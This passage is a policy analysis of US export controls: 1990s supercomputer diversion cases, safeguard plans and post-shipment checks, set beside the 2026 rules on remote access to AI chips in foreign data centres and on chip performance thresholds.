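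Silicon Graphics used a general licence meant for civilian buyers, and the following January it sent memory upgrades on the same basis, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's charges. Silicon Graphics (1997) said the buyer, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, had promised to model water pollution, the atmosphere and the safety of nuclear power plants. The company's head, Edward McCracken, said it had been naive not to know that the institute was also called Chelyabinsk-70. The company could easily have found out, because a 1995 Commerce Department directory listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility and the institute's own website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives. Silicon Graphics eventually pleaded guilty to two felonies and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines. It also paid a civil penalty of $182,000, which covered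 several other sales as well, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

IBM and Hewlett-Packard did ask permission to sell to these laboratories, and the government refused them in the same autumn that the Silicon Graphics machines arrived. The government learned of that delivery only in early 1997, when Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, boasted that the computers were ten times faster than any Russia had had before. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project told Congress that without this boast the United States would probably never have known.

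The 1996 rules made such sales easier to attempt and harder to prosecute. Before then, a company broke the law simply by shipping a fast computer to Russia without an individual licence. Afterwards, the exporter decided for itself whether a buyer was civilian, and Commerce had to show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer was not.

### Chinese institutes and an Indian upgrade

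The best-documented Chinese case concerned a Sun Microsystems server of about 2,700 MTOPS. In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller sold it to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but before delivery the buyer changed to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, which the reseller described as an educational institute. When American officials inquired, the Chinese trade ministry first denied that the Changsha institute had any military connection. The ministry then said that the real buyer was a company with military ties, that the statements about the computer's use were fictitious, and that the institute did not exist. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003), however, the institute did exist and taught missile and rocket technology. The server returned to the United States in November 1997.

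Silicon Graphics had also sold a computer to the Chinese Academy of Sciences in the spring of 1996 without an individual licence. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer* describes this machine as about twice as powerful as the one sold to Russia. The sale's legality depended on whether the Academy, which did civilian science and some missile work, counted as a military user. The government later brought 19 charges against Silicon Graphics but did not include this sale, perhaps because officials doubted they could prove that the Academy was a military user.

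In 1994 IBM installed a computer capable of 1.4 billion operations a second at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, India, which had failed to get a Cray a few years earlier. IBM upgraded the machine to 3.2 billion in March 1997 and 5.8 billion in June, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998), an article criticizing such exports. Commerce had licensed the original sale but not the upgrades. IBM relied on the exception for civilian buyers, although the British government listed the institute as a purchaser for India's missile programmes. A spokesman said IBM had no sign that anyone had used the machine for anything but university research. The Customs Service opened an investigation in June 1998.

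Goodman and colleagues had worried about this kind of upgrade, but the manufacturer carried this one out openly. The standard safeguard plan of the 2000s would have required the owner to get permission first. It is uncertain whether the Bangalore machine had a plan. If Commerce issued the licence after February 1994, a computer of about 1,400 MTOPS would not have needed a plan, because it was just below the new definition of a supercomputer.

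| Buyer | Computers | Licence | Safeguard plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arzamas-16, Russia | 17 from IBM, 1996–97 | None; Commerce had refused to license another model | None |
| Chelyabinsk-70, Russia | 4 from Silicon Graphics, 1996 | General licence, wrongly used | None |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 1 from Silicon Graphics, 1996 | No individual licence | None |
| Changsha Institute, China | 1 from Sun, 1997 | None | None |
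| Egyptian Army | 2 from Sun, 1997 | None | None |
| Indian Institute of Science | 1 from IBM, 1994, upgraded twice in 1997 | For the original machine, not for the upgrades | Uncertain |

A few enforcement cases involved licensed sales. In one, the Bureau of Industry and Security alleged that a Sun subsidiary had arranged a shipment to China in 1993 that broke a licence condition. In December 2003, Sun and two subsidiaries settled 24 charges, eight of them for breaching licence conditions, by paying $291,000. Sun had also altered a certificate about an end user and submitted it in response to a subpoena. The bureau's announcement does not name the conditions that Sun broke, so they may have concerned paperwork rather than the use of the computers. Ben-Gurion University seems to be the only buyer under safeguards that was publicly accused of using its computer for forbidden research. The accusation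 was made in 1997, and the United States published no evidence for it.

### Advance notice and compulsory checks

Congress responded with a measure in the defence authorization act for fiscal 1998. Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, and Ronald Dellums, its senior Democrat, sponsored the measure. The White House objected, and the national security adviser threatened a veto, but President Clinton signed the act on 18 November 1997.

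Under the act, an exporter had to notify Commerce before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a third-tier country. Commerce passed the notice to the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the arms control agency, and if any agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President had to give Congress 180 days' notice before raising the 2,000 MTOPS level. Commerce also had to carry out a post-shipment check on every computer above that level sent to a third-tier country, whether or not the sale had needed a licence.

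In January 1998 the Commerce Department proposed that buyers report on their own use of the computers. A computer executive called the idea "wacko" because the United States could hardly enforce it abroad. Milhollin said the department was "treating supercomputers like blenders and fishing rods", meaning the buyer would just send in a card.

The notices had a modest effect on sales. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999) covers the 938 that the agencies reviewed between February 1998 and March 1999:

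| Outcome | Notices |
| --- | --- |
| Went ahead without a licence | 828 |
| Returned as incomplete | 9 |
| Needed a licence, and Commerce approved it | 16 |
| Needed a licence, and Commerce refused it | 6 |
| Needed a licence, and Commerce returned the application without a decision | 79 |

Returning an application blocked the sale unless the exporter applied again. Commerce had no system for tracking this and relied on its officers' memories. Some exporters switched to a computer just below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed neither a notice nor a licence.

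Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had already received fast computers without a licence, and Commerce approved only one of those nine sales. This suggests the agencies knew things about some customers that the exporters did not. For example, the arms control agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications organisations because it believed they had close ties to the armed forces.

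But the agencies could object only to buyers they knew something about. A November 1998 Defense Department study acknowledged that when officials had no information on a buyer, they assumed it was legitimate. It also warned that a foreign buyer could have an American company file the notice, and that this company might know nothing about how the computer would really be used.

All 16 approved licences required the buyer to comply with a safeguard plan, so fewer than 2 per cent of the notices led to a supervised computer. Exporters also applied directly for 146 licences, mostly for buyers or machines that clearly needed one, and some of those sales would have had plans too.

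### Checks made and checks refused

Post-shipment checks had been rare. In the three years before the new law took full effect, American embassies made 20 checks on computers, and special teams from Washington visited another 19 sites in 1997, according to GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998).

During the first year of the new law, American companies exported 390 computers that Commerce had to check. Commerce had checked 104 of them, or 27 per cent, by the time it reported to Congress. Teams of two agents went abroad for two or three weeks at a time, twice to Russia and once each to Israel, Egypt and India. They recorded each computer's serial number and looked for signs of an upgrade. They also asked whether anyone had remote access and why, and considered whether the building's security seemed too strict for a commercial site.

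Commerce described all 104 completed checks as favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the terms of the sale. But GAO found that another check, still unfinished, had turned up two computers that a distributor had apparently sold to a military user. The visits could therefore find diverted computers, and the real rate of problems was above zero.

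Of the 286 computers that Commerce had not checked, 187 were in China. The Chinese government had refused such visits since the early 1980s as an infringement of its sovereignty. In June 1998 it agreed to allow some. The terms were secret, but the House committee under Christopher Cox, which was investigating American technology in China, described several Chinese conditions:

- American requests were not binding.
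- A Chinese ministry would carry out the check, and American officials could attend only by invitation.
- China would decide when a check took place, and whether it took place at all.
- No check could take place more than six months after the computer arrived.

A Commerce official gave a somewhat more favorable account, saying that the ministry made its checks in the presence of the American commercial attaché. By 12 November 1998, Commerce had completed only one check in China under the agreement, and one more was pending.

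The agreement did not cover computers that had arrived before it, or later ones without an end-user certificate from the Chinese government. Most civilian buyers had no certificate because their computers needed no licence. Commerce told GAO that asking to see these computers would be futile and a poor use of its staff. Commerce planned to make exporters seek certificates in more cases, but the Chinese office that issued them reportedly had five employees.

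Access was also limited in friendlier countries. Britain, Germany and France did not let American officials make checks, but did the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. In other cases Commerce might not have known where to check. GAO found that some companies had reported a dealer as the end user, or had given a computer's purpose as "resale".

Checks remained rare after 2000. GAO's *Post-Shipment Verification Provides Limited Assurance That Dual-Use Items Are Being Properly Used* (2004) reports that Commerce approved 26,340 licences for dual-use goods of all kinds in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. Nearly 7,700 of these were for countries of concern, and officials made 428 checks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Dual-Use Exports Largely Go Unchecked*. The checks equal less than 2 per cent of all licences, or about 6 per cent of those for countries of concern if all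 the checks were made there. The trade publication FreightWaves reports that the visiting officials often did not check the licence conditions and lacked the technical training to judge whether the buyer was meeting them. GAO's audit covered machine tools and chemicals as well as computers, so it does not show how well officials checked safeguard plans.

### Where a computer stands and what it computes

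An official with a serial number can confirm within minutes that a computer is where it should be. This shows that nobody has moved the machine to a weapons laboratory, but it reveals very little about what the computer has been calculating, because a finished calculation leaves behind only files, which the user can delete or copy elsewhere. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used, and that the officials who made the checks had no training in computers and could not detect this.

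An inspector who read a computer's usage log might find a user the licence did not cover, or see that a weather computer was busy all night although the forecast took five hours. To learn what problem an approved user had been solving, the inspector would also have to examine the program and its data. GAO said such an examination was possible but would be costly and intrusive.

By 1998 Commerce was using none of its inspection rights under the safeguard plans. Its officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did so, that they had made no short-notice visits, and that they did no remote monitoring. They considered the exporter ultimately responsible for monitoring compliance.

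This left the manufacturers responsible for deterrence, on which the whole policy relied. Some may well have been diligent, as Cray apparently was in India, but the government had no independent way of knowing.

Engineers had been trying to automate the work. In 1994 several American projects were in advanced development:

- an operating system that would run only approved programs
- a sealed recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that would store a permanent record of the computer's use
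- software that would stop the computer unless the manufacturer renewed it at fixed dates
- programs that would search long logs for the few entries worth a human's attention

The Cox committee considered the last of these the most promising. But nobody had shown that any of them was at once cheap, sensitive enough to catch most misuse, and hard for a determined owner to defeat. An operating system that ran only approved programs would have suited a university much less well than a bank or a weather centre, where inspection was already easiest.

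### Foreign nationals at American weapons laboratories

The Cox committee also looked at computers in the United States. It argued that the nuclear weapons laboratories had let foreign scientists use fast computers without the required export licences.

The argument rests on the idea of a "deemed export". If someone in the United States gives a foreign visitor controlled technology or the source code of controlled software, the law treats this as an export to the visitor's home country. An American engineer who shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague in New Mexico may therefore need the same licence as one who posts it to Beijing. The committee thought that using a laboratory's computer should generally count as an export too, including use over the internet from abroad. It believed Chinese visitors should have had access only to computers no faster than those the United States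 would let China buy, especially for military work. Stephen Bryen of the Pentagon had argued for much the same principle in the 1985 dispute over university machines.

Commerce officials could not remember any of the weapons laboratories applying for such a licence. The laboratories did not measure their computers' performance in MTOPS, and many had difficulty converting from the units they used. The committee found that foreigners were using one computer that was modest by the laboratories' standards but well above the licensing threshold. A programme to simulate nuclear tests also gave hundreds of students and staff at five universities access to the laboratories' computers. Up to half of them were foreign nationals, and the committee said that some might have ties to foreign intelligence services. The laboratories treated permanent residents of the United States as citizens, although a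 Chinese scientist with that status could return to China.

These findings show that the laboratories had paid little attention to the rule, but they are weaker evidence that the laboratories broke it. The committee described the rule as covering the release of technology and source code, and a visitor who runs his own program on a computer does not necessarily receive either. The same interpretation would have applied to every American university with a fast computer and a Chinese student. The committee did not give the number of foreign users on any one machine or describe a case of one running a weapons program. It pointed out that without effective audits of what Chinese users ran, the laboratories could not rule this out.

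In November 1998 the Energy Secretary issued a plan that included a task force to review foreign nationals' use of the laboratories' computers and report within six months. A counterintelligence study had raised the subject in July. The plan did not settle whether the laboratories had needed licences for this access.

### The committee's evidence and the replies

The Republican-controlled House created the Cox committee in June 1998, during a dispute over whether the Clinton administration had let satellite companies help China improve its rockets. But four of the nine members were Democrats, and all nine approved the report. The report's account of the checks in China came largely from the Commerce Department itself, and GAO's figures from the following year support it.

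The committee's count of computers in China is less reliable. It said that China might have received 603 fast American computers since 1996, but 434 of these were proposed sales that exporters had given notice of in the first nine months of 1998. Commerce counted only 390 exports to all third-tier countries in the year to November 1998. Fewer than 200 of those could have gone to China, unless officials had checked more machines there than they reported, so more than 200 of the 434 had apparently not been shipped.

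The committee also judged that China had been using fast computers for nuclear weapons work, though it acknowledged that information about Chinese military use was limited. This judgment may well have been right, since American intelligence had found in 1994 that weapon scientists were using the Galaxy-II, a Chinese-built computer in Beijing. In its chapter on computers, however, the committee did not identify any American computer used for such work. For the American machines, it relied mainly on what they could do and who had bought them.

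The administration had already answered similar charges in 1997. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, rejected the view that China was an enemy and said that the policy supported engagement with China and American jobs, according to Johnston. In July 1999, a few weeks after the public version of the committee's report appeared, the administration raised the thresholds again and announced that exporters would soon have to give advance notice only for computers above 6,500 MTOPS.

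The law still required a check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS. If an American company sold a 3,000-MTOPS server to a Chinese university after the change, Commerce would have no advance notice of the sale but would still have to visit the machine. The Chinese government could refuse the visit because the sale had not required an end-user certificate and the university did not have one.

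## User restrictions on AI data centres compared with safeguard plans

In the 1980s a Soviet physicist on a research visit could use a supercomputer that no American company could ship to Moscow. Chinese companies can now get similar access remotely by renting American AI chips in data centres in other countries. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips that serve large customers of this kind.

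Officials justify the new rule by comparing it with controls on shipping. The rule's text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls it "a logical extension of existing controls", since exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere. The press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round those restrictions through third countries. The parallels with safeguard plans come from comparing the old and new texts, and the officials who wrote the rule may not have had them in mind.

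### What the November rule covers

For years the Commerce Department did not apply export rules to providing computing capacity over a network. It adopted this position in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Cox committee had argued the opposite in 1999. Safeguard plans could restrict remote users only because the owner of a particular machine had agreed to conditions on it. A data centre that had agreed to no such conditions could rent its chips to companies in countries where it could not have shipped them.

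The new rule narrows this position by attaching a condition to the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of aggregate TPP (total processing performance, a measure of peak speed). Nvidia's H200 chip has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them, or 95 servers with eight chips each, would reach the threshold.

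Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre with 20,000 H200s, and a Chinese-owned games company in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 of them. That is 15.8 million TPP, so the rule applies. If the operator has not yet bought the chips and the seller knows of the plan, the seller needs a licence. If the chips are already in Malaysia, the operator needs one before it starts serving the customer, even if it bought the chips for another purpose. The department decides each application case by case. The operator would not need a licence under this rule if the customer rented only 700 chips, or if it rented 1,000 to run a commercial recommender system, the kind of program that suggests products in an online shop.

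Data centres count as one if their operators have networked them to share work and data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the chips that serve Chinese-owned customers from the rest. It is less clear whether chips rented by several unrelated Chinese customers also count together, because the official text refers to "an entity" in one passage and to "companies" in others. If they do, an operator has to keep a running total across all these customers.

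Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat resembles the old control over spare parts, except that an AI data centre depends on the United States more for its next generation of chips than for repairs. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are open to dispute. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so its terms may still change.

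A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because officials think diversion is more likely there. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. The Malaysian operator would therefore need a licence for every purchase of chips that an American competitor in Malaysia could buy without one.

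The rule concerns exports, so it seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a bill that was before Congress in February 2026. The bill would bring some foreign remote use of American data centres under export control law and require stricter customer checks. Stephen Bryen of the Pentagon complained about a similar gap in 1985. In that case the government could have refused visas to foreign scientists, but a remote customer does not need a visa.

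### The terms for China and for approved data centres

The November rule mainly determines when someone needs a licence. Two earlier rules set more detailed conditions on users and are closer to a safeguard plan.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips up to about the level of the H200. To qualify, the exporter must make nine certifications, several of them about who will use the chips. The summary of the November rule lists no change to these terms.

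The second created a class of approved foreign data centres, which can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. According to the Federal Register (2024), applicants must be outside the embargoed countries and satisfy a committee that includes the Defense, Energy and State Departments. In June 2026, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, an unofficial copy of the regulations, still listed the information applicants must supply. The approval programme is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the government never enforced, so it probably survives the November rule, which withdrew most of that scheme.

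| Condition | Safeguard list of 1996 | Chips for China, January 2026 | Approved data centres, October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted users | Citizens of seven countries | Military, weapons-related and blacklisted parties | May include people working for entities or countries of concern |
| Remote use | Only with permission, usually over a dedicated line | Allowed after screening; Commerce receives a list of remote users linked to eight countries and territories | Allowed; Commerce receives a list of current and potential customers |
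| Logs | Staff read them daily and keep them for a year | Not among the certifications | A logging and monitoring plan, and reports twice a year |
| Inspection | At least once a year, on short notice | Commerce may confirm the exporter's statements by any method it thinks appropriate | The operator agrees to on-site reviews by American officials |
| Amount of use | A monthly limit on processor time | A limit on total exports to China, none for each user | May include a limit for entities or countries of concern |
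| Programs | Staff read and certify them | No review of programs, but limits on sharing trained models | A plan stating how much computing power each use needs |
| Buyer's government | Certifies the buyer's declaration | Not among the certifications | Gives the United States assurances of safe and secure use |

As with the 1996 list, officials choose the conditions for each approved data centre, so one operator may face more of them than another.

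The January terms are in the same supplement to the regulations as the surviving safeguard plan requirement. A company exporting a high-performance computer to India must still submit a plan signed by the end user, while a company exporting H200s to China makes the certifications itself. It also obtains a description of the customer's screening procedures and passes it to Commerce. Commerce therefore depends mainly on the exporter's sales staff for information about a foreign customer's customers. Silicon Graphics similarly relied on a customer's word in 1996, when a Russian laboratory promised to use its computers to model water pollution.

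The January terms also require an independent check of the hardware. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter has stated. The consultant in the 1996 list, by contrast, audited what people did with the computer. A laboratory can measure a chip precisely before it leaves the country, but cannot determine from the test who will use it.

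One of the January terms extends an idea from the safeguard plans, which barred owners from running programs on behalf of restricted nationals, who could otherwise have collected the results. The valuable result of training an AI model is its weights, the numbers that make up the model, which anyone can copy as a file. A company in China that rents out the licensed chips may not give a military or blacklisted party remote access to any algorithm trained on them. Neither the company nor its customers may transfer the weights to anyone not named in the licence application unless Commerce agrees. Read literally, this would stop customers from publishing their models for anyone to download, as many Chinese companies do. It is unclear whether officials intended this, and they could hardly enforce it once a file is online.

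### Headquarters instead of citizenship

The old ban on restricted nationals depended on a person's passport, while the present rules depend mostly on the person's employer and who owns it. A Chinese engineer at a French carmaker can use as many rented chips as the carmaker will pay for, but a French engineer at a Chinese company's Paris subsidiary counts towards the threshold.

The Commerce Department has applied the headquarters test to shipments of advanced chips since November 2023. In May 2026 it confirmed that the test covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any country, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A headquarters test suits controls aimed at companies that train large models, since no single visiting scientist could pay for the chips. It also spares universities and employers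 from asking people about their nationality, which caused much of the anger in 1985. But ownership is harder to check than the nationality on a passport, because a company may belong to a fund that belongs to a trust.

The recommender exemption resembles the lighter terms that banks and airlines could get in 1996, since both depend on the customer keeping to its stated purpose. But a company that rents 1,000 chips to recommend videos can load a different program the same day, while a bank owned its computer and ran a few programs on it for years.

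### What an operator can see of a customer's work

A supercomputer centre of the 1980s might have had a few hundred users, and its staff could read their programs. A large cloud company has many thousands of customers. It commonly rents them virtual machines, each of which uses part of a physical computer but behaves like a separate one. Customers can install whatever software they like on these machines and change it without asking the company.

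The operator's billing records show who rented which chips, when and for how long, which is most of what the 1996 usage log had to contain. The operator can also measure electricity use, the amount of data stored and the traffic between machines without opening any files. It could use these measurements to compile something like the statistical profiles that the 1996 list required.

Such a profile can help distinguish broad kinds of work. Training a large model from scratch typically keeps hundreds or thousands of chips busy for weeks, and the chips exchange results constantly. A service that answers users' questions is busier by day than at night, and its chips can work in small groups that exchange little data with one another. If a customer rents 1,000 chips to run a chatbot and they all work at full power for six weeks, the operator has reason to ask the customer what the chips are being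 used for.

The signs are less clear for newer training methods, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the best ones, because much of that work looks like answering users. A customer could also disguise a training run by slowing it down or adding pointless work, though it would have to pay for the wasted time. Measuring electricity or traffic cannot show what a model is for, and training a model to plan deliveries may look just like training one to plan air strikes. Supercomputer inspectors had the same trouble telling calculations for an aircraft wing from those for a missile, even though they were allowed to read the program.

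Encryption makes reading the program even harder. Customers routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit, and recent AI chips can also protect a program and its data while the program runs, so that even the operator's staff cannot read them. Companies use this feature to keep trade secrets from the cloud provider. The operator would still know how many chips the customer had rented and for how long.

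### Old conditions at the new scale

The old conditions that required a person to read each program would be impractical for a data centre with thousands of customers. If the Malaysian data centre had 3,000 customers, each changing one program a day, and a specialist needed an hour to read each program, the operator would need 375 specialists working eight hours a day. Many of the files they checked would also be encrypted. Guarded terminal rooms and dedicated lines would be equally unworkable for customers who connect from thousands of offices.

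Identity checks, logs and limits on use scale much better, because software can apply them to every customer. In 1999 the Cox committee thought automatic searches of usage records were promising. Cloud companies now run such searches routinely, at least to catch people who do not pay.

A limit on amounts also reduces the number of customers who need closer attention. At most 26 customers could each rent 760 of the Malaysian centre's 20,000 chips at the same time. A committee of experts, like the peer review groups that the 1996 list required at universities, could discuss 26 projects a month. It could ask what each customer was training, compare the answer with the usage profile, and leave the other customers alone. The committee could start from the plan that approved data centres must submit, which states how much computing power each use requires.

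The old limits capped processor time each month, whereas the November threshold is set in TPP, which measures speed. A customer just below the threshold can therefore run its 700 chips all year. It could not train a model as quickly as a company with 50,000 chips, but the threshold does not cap the total amount of work it can do.

Counting exported hardware has become easier. In 1998 Commerce had to look for a few hundred computers scattered over many countries. Tens of thousands of AI chips may now be at one address, where an inspector can count the racks in an afternoon. The inspector would also need billing records to learn who had been renting the chips. Approved data centres agree to reviews meant to guard against the "misuse" of computing power as well as its diversion, which suggests that officials expect to see such records. Commerce had similar rights under its safeguard plans in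 the 1990s but had stopped using them by 1998.

### Renting and shipping

The main argument for conditions on users is that controls on shipping can fail without them, because a company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent it. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, an older analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the Chinese company iFlyTek rented access to restricted Nvidia A100 chips through third parties. Conditions on users can also permit harmless work that a ban on exports would prevent. The Commerce Department made this case for approved data centres in 2024, citing benefits to medicine and education.

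Renting also gives a government more control than exporting chips, because an operator can close a customer's account in minutes but nobody can recall a chip from Shanghai. For similar reasons, American and Russian specialists writing about supercomputers in 1994 preferred that Russians use a machine in a NATO country remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the licence terms for H200s are hard to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. China's record of refusing or delaying visits in the 1990s supports this argument.

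American policy in 2026 has only partly followed this reasoning. In January the government made it easier to ship H200s to China, where it is least able to monitor their use. The same rule kept a presumption of refusal for chips going to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, including in countries that might admit inspectors. In November the government required licences for large rentals in those countries. Caution about rentals may be justified, since a foreign data centre can offer faster chips than the January rule allows into China. For the H200 itself, however, stricter controls outside China than inside it are hard to defend on grounds of supervision.

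### Privacy, cost and intermediaries

Cloud customers have reason to object to inspection even if they have nothing to do with China. A drug company in Singapore may not want its data centre operator to tell a foreign government what it is working on or how much computing power it needs. The 2024 rule partly allows for this by letting an applicant withhold its customer list where the law prohibits disclosure. Conditions that use only billing records and ownership are less intrusive than reading customers' programs, but a sudden order for 5,000 chips would still reveal that the customer is planning something large.

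The Commerce Department expected the January rule to bring 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes for each application. That estimate cannot include the work of screening a data centre's customers or describing its security. Large cloud companies already check customers against sanctions lists and could probably add questions about ownership fairly cheaply. A small operator in Jakarta would find it harder to trace a customer's shareholders through several countries, and might turn away anyone who appeared to be Chinese.

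Intermediaries are probably the most serious weakness. A company with no visible link to China could rent 5,000 chips and let a Chinese company use them. The November rule covers indirect access and requires operators to look for indirect ownership, but share registers don't record contracts between private companies. Stan reports that American officials already suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but would work well enough for running many copies of a finished model.

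In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but it suspended the change that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a data centre in China that screens its remote users against the blacklist may miss a listed company's subsidiary that trades under another name.

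The safeguard plans of the 2000s partly addressed the problem of intermediaries with an addendum signed at each remote site. A data centre could similarly require any customer that resells computing power to name its large customers and accept the same conditions. A dishonest reseller would sign and lie, as the buyers of some American computers did in 1996. But the operator could check the names against usage records, and the government could prosecute the false statement if it could reach the person who signed it.

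## Whether limits on AI chips will erode as the MTOPS limits did

Like the old safeguard plans, conditions on the users of AI data centres apply only above a certain level of performance, so they too could lapse as ordinary hardware gets faster.

James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), is one of the few writers on AI chips who mention the supercomputer limits. In CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, he argues that buyers got round the MTOPS threshold by combining slower chips, and that officials had to keep raising it because chips steadily improved. Both points fit what happened after 1991. He also says the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry, and expects the limits on AI chips to do the same. He gives no evidence that the earlier controls had this effect, and in 1998 GAO still rated China's best confirmed computer well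 below the American machines that Chinese civilian buyers could get without a licence.

Others argue from broader history. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, finds that the list of controlled goods grew over time, which weakened enforcement, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) doubt that any gap the chip controls create will last long, citing Britain's failed attempt to keep textile machinery from its rivals during the industrial revolution. But supporters of the controls may need the gap to last only a few years, and the British example does not show whether it will.

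*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, because computing power largely determines what an AI system can do. The comparison is limited because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has hardly changed since 1991, while the amount of hardware needed for a given calculation keeps shrinking.

### How the rules rate an AI chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first limited exports of AI chips in October 2022. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

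TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and b is the length of the numbers in bits. Each step counts twice because it contains two operations. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts.

A chip that performs 500 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 500 × 16, or 16,000, about the same as an Nvidia H200. If it handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, its TPP is still 16,000. CTP, the old measure, would have raised the chip's rating by two-thirds for the 8-bit work, so TPP corrects one of CTP's known faults. But like CTP, TPP is a theoretical peak, and it covers only a single chip, whereas CTP added up all the processors in a computer.

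The 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These chips had nearly the same computing power as the restricted models but slower links. A year later BIS dropped the condition on links, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the new rule covered both chips.

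BIS also added a limit that the MTOPS rules lacked, on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that without this limit, buyers could combine many small chips to equal a restricted one. For example, a manufacturer might divide an 800-square-millimetre design with a TPP of 9,600 into three chips of 3,200 each. All three would be below the 4,800 threshold, but their density would still be 12, and the rule covers any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The manufacturer would have to divide the design into seven chips to avoid the rule.

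TPP also leaves out memory, as CTP did. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory took more than three years to double. Peak speed is therefore becoming a worse guide to how well a chip runs a large model. In January 2026 BIS partly addressed this by adding a memory limit to its terms for China.

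| Date | What the rule limits | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | One chip | 4,800 TPP combined with links of 600 gigabytes a second |
| October 2022 | A supercomputer | 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet |
| October 2023 | One chip | 4,800 TPP, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92; lighter terms for some weaker chips |
| December 2024 | Memory chips for AI processors | More than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre |
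| January 2025, never enforced | Total sales | TPP quotas for countries, and an exemption for small orders |
| January 2026 | One chip sold to China | Case-by-case review below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth |
| November 2026 | Computing power for Chinese-owned customers of a data centre | 12 million TPP |

BIS has issued at least eight further rules on these chips since October 2022, though some, such as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), mainly made corrections. The MTOPS threshold rose seven times between 1991 and 2002. By contrast, most of the substantive changes to the chip rules before 2026 tightened them, and their basic figure of 4,800 has not changed.

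The main relaxation came in January 2026. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that, under the earlier terms, the best Nvidia chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one Nvidia could sell to China. The H200 reduced that ratio to 3.54. In the Federal Register (2026), BIS cited the benefits of American leadership in AI. It did not argue that the H200 had become uncontrollable, as officials had argued about computers in the 1990s. It also limited shipments of each product to China to half of what American customers had received. Exporters still need a licence, so officials can still impose conditions, which they could not do for a computer once the MTOPS threshold had risen above its performance.

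The measure that replaced MTOPS in 2006 is still used for whole computers, and its threshold has kept rising from the original 0.75 weighted teraflops. According to a comment that BIS answered, the threshold was 29 by October 2023 and was about to rise to 70.

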